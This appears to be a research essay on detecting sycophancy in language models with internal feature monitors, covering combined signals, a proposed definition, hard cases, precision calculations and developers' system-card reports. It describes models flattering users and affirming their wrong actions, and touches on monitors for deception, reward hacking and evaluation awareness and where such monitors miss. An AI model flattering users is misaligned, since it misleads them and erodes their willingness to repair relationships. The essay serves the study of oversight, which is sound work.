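Whether one feature covers sycophancy in general has to be tested. Wang, Zou and Wu chose their features from pairs of answers covering seven kinds of conflict, including false premises, bad plans and biased judgements. The chosen feature was among the 50 that increased most in 47.7% of pairs in the smallest model and 78.0% in the largest. Coverage of spontaneous sycophancy could be lower, because the models wrote these sycophantic answers on instruction. An auditor relying on a single feature would probably miss many cases, although the argument from shared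 signals doesn't prove that every such feature must fail.

### A combination of signals

The strongest reply is that a combination of signals could mark the fault even if no single feature does. A monitor would raise an alert when three conditions hold:

alert = (the truth signal marks the claim as false) and (the model agrees) and (it has no legitimate reason to agree)

A request for fiction, for example, could be a legitimate reason for deference. Wang, Zou and Wu recognise a similar need for separate measurements in their work on harmful requests. They write that until someone independently measures whether a model recognises that a request is harmful, the claim that it knows this but complies to please the user remains a hypothesis.

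Combining signals also combines their errors. If the monitor judges each of the three conditions correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will catch 0.9³, or 73%, of sycophantic replies. It will also wrongly flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, of replies that meet only two of the conditions, and 0.9% of replies that meet only one.

Ordinary agreement with a true claim meets two of the conditions, so only the truth signal can prevent a false alarm. Its reliability is also the most in doubt, because Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth worked poorly on sycophantic replies.

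### A stated boundary

The monitor also needs a definition of a legitimate reason. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* argues that better detectors cannot settle the matter until someone specifies the boundary, because the same kind of reply can be appropriate in one context and sycophantic in another. It proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if all of the following are true:

- The user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or self-image.
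- The reply shifts towards it.
- The shift makes the reply less sound, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, overstating certainty or omitting a needed correction.

In one of its examples, a user says that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is clear enough for a top conference. One reply acknowledges the introduction's strengths but recommends checking whether it motivates the problem. Another says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that more revision isn't worth much time. Only the second reply counts as sycophantic, so the definition can apply to judgements that have no reference answer.

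A single conversation can't show whether the user's view changed the model's reply. The paper suggests comparing versions of the prompt. In the original, the user is certain that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea. A neutral version says only that people were quiet and asks how to interpret this, and a third adds that the user may be reading too much into it. An auditor could run all three and see whether the model's interpretation follows the user's. Comparing the activations could then show where any difference arises, much as Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without an opinion.

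In a pilot, three annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, applied the definition to 48 invented conversations. Pairs of annotators gave the same final label 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. A monitor trained on such labels would learn from some labels that people dispute. The invented conversations were also simpler than many real ones.

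### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks the model to play a comic tour guide who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The truth signal may mark the guide's claim as false while the model affirms it, but the user's request is a legitimate reason to affirm it. The combined monitor handles this correctly if it detects the fiction. If the user then steps out of the story and asks whether the guide is right, that reason no longer applies, even though the story is still in the prompt. The truth signal may also have changed by then, since Lampinen and colleagues found that it can depend on the role a model is playing. Some of the features that Bohacek and colleagues found respond to role-play itself, which is a further problem for a monitor built on them.

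A debater who asks for a one-sided speech does not want the other side's best arguments, but *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* counts the omission of relevant alternatives as a possible loss of soundness. If the debater also mentions believing in the cause, an auditor who applies this strictly could label the speech sycophantic. Treating any explicit request as a legitimate reason would fix this, but it would also excuse an email that a user requests to hide a mistake from a client. *FIGS* gives its worst score to ready-to-send text whose purpose is the concealment the user wants. A debate audience expects advocacy, but the client expects an honest account, and a monitor may not be able to tell which audience will read the text.

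A user who prefers dogs to cats is the authority on that preference. Agreement does no harm, and the truth signal has nothing to mark as false, so the monitor correctly doesn't flag it. But it also wouldn't flag a model that told one user that dogs make better pets and another that cats do, as in Buchan's tests. That inconsistency matters little in small talk, but more if the user wanted an independent recommendation. The monitor would also miss excessive praise for a bad poem, because the truth signal would again have nothing to mark as false.

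After a death, a relative might say that nobody could have done anything more. The model usually can't know whether this is true, but it can acknowledge the grief without confirming the claim. *FIGS* has a deletion test that helps to separate comfort from endorsement. The evaluator removes the strongest sentence from text the user could send and checks what is lost. If only warmth is lost, that indicates a minor lapse, but a lost verdict or recommended action indicates a more serious one. Researchers could try a similar test inside the network by ablating features for warmth and checking whether the reply still endorses the claim. They would still have to decide whether comfort can ever justify saying something unfounded, because measuring activations can't settle that question.

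The combined monitor does worst when the user is right and the model is wrong. If the model has learned a wrong date for a treaty, its truth signal may mark the user's correct date as false. If the model then accepts the correction and the user has given no source, the monitor flags this good reply because it detects agreement with a claim marked false and no legitimate reason for agreeing. Training a model to avoid such alerts would teach it to stick to its mistakes when users correct them. The truth signal can show at most what the model represents as true, so auditors need an independent answer key for at least a sample of conversations.

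### Validation without a fact to check

Many conversations have no correct answer to check a model's response against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models explicitly affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate was zero on one of the three sets of prompts. That set contained 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

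The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes an example in which someone asks whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and regretted the lack of bins. The intention may have been good, and parks often do have bins, so a truth probe might not flag anything in the reply as false.

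The agreement signal can fail too. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them. The reply validates the user while contradicting their statement. A signal that tracks literal agreement could register this as disagreement, in which case the combined monitor would raise no alert.

These cases matter because of their effect on users. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants discussed a real conflict of their own, the differences were about 25% and 10%, respectively. In a separate experiment, warm wording had no significant effect on either measure compared with machine-like wording. The verdict mattered more than the tone, which suggests that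 monitoring warmth would measure the wrong thing. Participants also rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, so user satisfaction can't replace an answer key.

Community judgement is also an imperfect standard. Cheng and colleagues note that the Reddit verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, although judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they say they aim to measure how common affirmation is, not to define ideal behaviour, which varies between people and cultures. *FIGS* is more lenient about affirmation. A model that only tells a user in the chat that they were right in a dispute can score no worse than 2 on a scale where 4 is worst.

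An auditor can avoid choosing a standard by presenting the same facts of a dispute twice, once from each person's side. If the model's verdict supports whichever person is asking, the model favours the user. This test works even when nobody can say who was right.

### How many alerts would be right

A monitor can seem accurate in testing and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations are sycophantic, and a monitor detects 85% of those but also raises an alert on 10% of the rest. It produces 170 true alerts and 980 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is

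170 / (170 + 980) ≈ 15%

If the detection rate stayed the same, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.7% for half of the alerts to be correct.

Precision also depends on how common the fault is. *Sycophantic Praise* reports rates of excessive praise for several models and subjects. The table shows how the same illustrative monitor would perform at the paper's rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

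| Subject | Replies with excessive praise | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 41.9% | 86% |
| Economics | 1.3% | 10% |
| Chemistry | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The monitor would be most useful for moral questions, but a truth signal is least likely to help with those. An error rate measured on chemistry questions may not apply to moral ones. Most of the excessive praise was for the user's answer rather than for the user or their effort. *Sycophantic Praise* suggests this may make the praise harder to detect with general measures of sentiment.

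Published accuracies are hard to convert into precision because test sets are often small and made up of clear-cut cases. Bohacek and colleagues report that their best classifier distinguished sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies with 98% to 100% accuracy on three new sets of scenarios. Those percentages are consistent with about 60 replies per set, of which perhaps 40 were not sycophantic. Even with no false alarms among 40 replies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, which would mean nearly 700 false alerts in the example above. The test also used the most extreme rewrites and had no separate category for replies that were both warm and accurate.

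It is also unclear how much the classifier improves on asking another language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified only 60% to 64% of the replies correctly on the original dataset. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the supposedly neutral replies an average rating of 6 on a scale from −10 (rejecting) to +10 (sycophantic). A judge that called all the neutral replies sycophantic and got everything else right would score 67% on a balanced test. Some of the gap between Gemini and the classifier may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as neutral.

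An auditor could select conversations with a monitor that takes little compute, then remove the user's opinion from the selected conversations and rerun only those. If this second check had the same error rates as the monitor and made independent errors, about 145 true alerts and 98 false ones would remain, a precision of 60%. Together, the two checks would miss 55 of the 200 sycophantic conversations. In practice, they would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

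Estimating how common sycophancy is requires less precision. If p is the true share of sycophantic conversations, then

p = (share of alerts − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.115 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 2%, even though most individual alerts are wrong. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the real rate were 11% and the auditor still assumed 10%, the estimate would be 3.3%. An auditor comparing two versions of a model would therefore need to measure the error rates separately for each.

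### What developers have reported

A search of system cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) and interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026 found no audit of a deployed model that used an internal readout of sycophancy. Bohacek and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, tested their readout on an open model from Meta.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) lists two kinds of sycophancy test, one using set prompts and one using an automated auditor, and puts its interpretability investigations in a separate section. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 also covered sycophancy.

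The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) links the two kinds of work most closely. For it, Anthropic tried sparse-autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools. In some experiments, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (recognition that it is being tested) and ran evaluations that included deception and sycophancy. Such an experiment can show whether a model defers more when it is less able to recognise a test, but it doesn't show whether a given reply is sycophantic, because the representations it inhibits are about testing.

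Anthropic has also monitored internal features on a larger scale. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's later training and flagged those in which a chosen feature reached its 99th percentile. The system then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. The summary's examples of monitored concepts include reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, but not sycophancy. A sycophancy feature would be simple to add, but a 99th-percentile threshold suits rare events. In the example of 10,000 conversations, it would flag 100 and miss at least half of the 200 sycophantic ones, even if every flag were correct.
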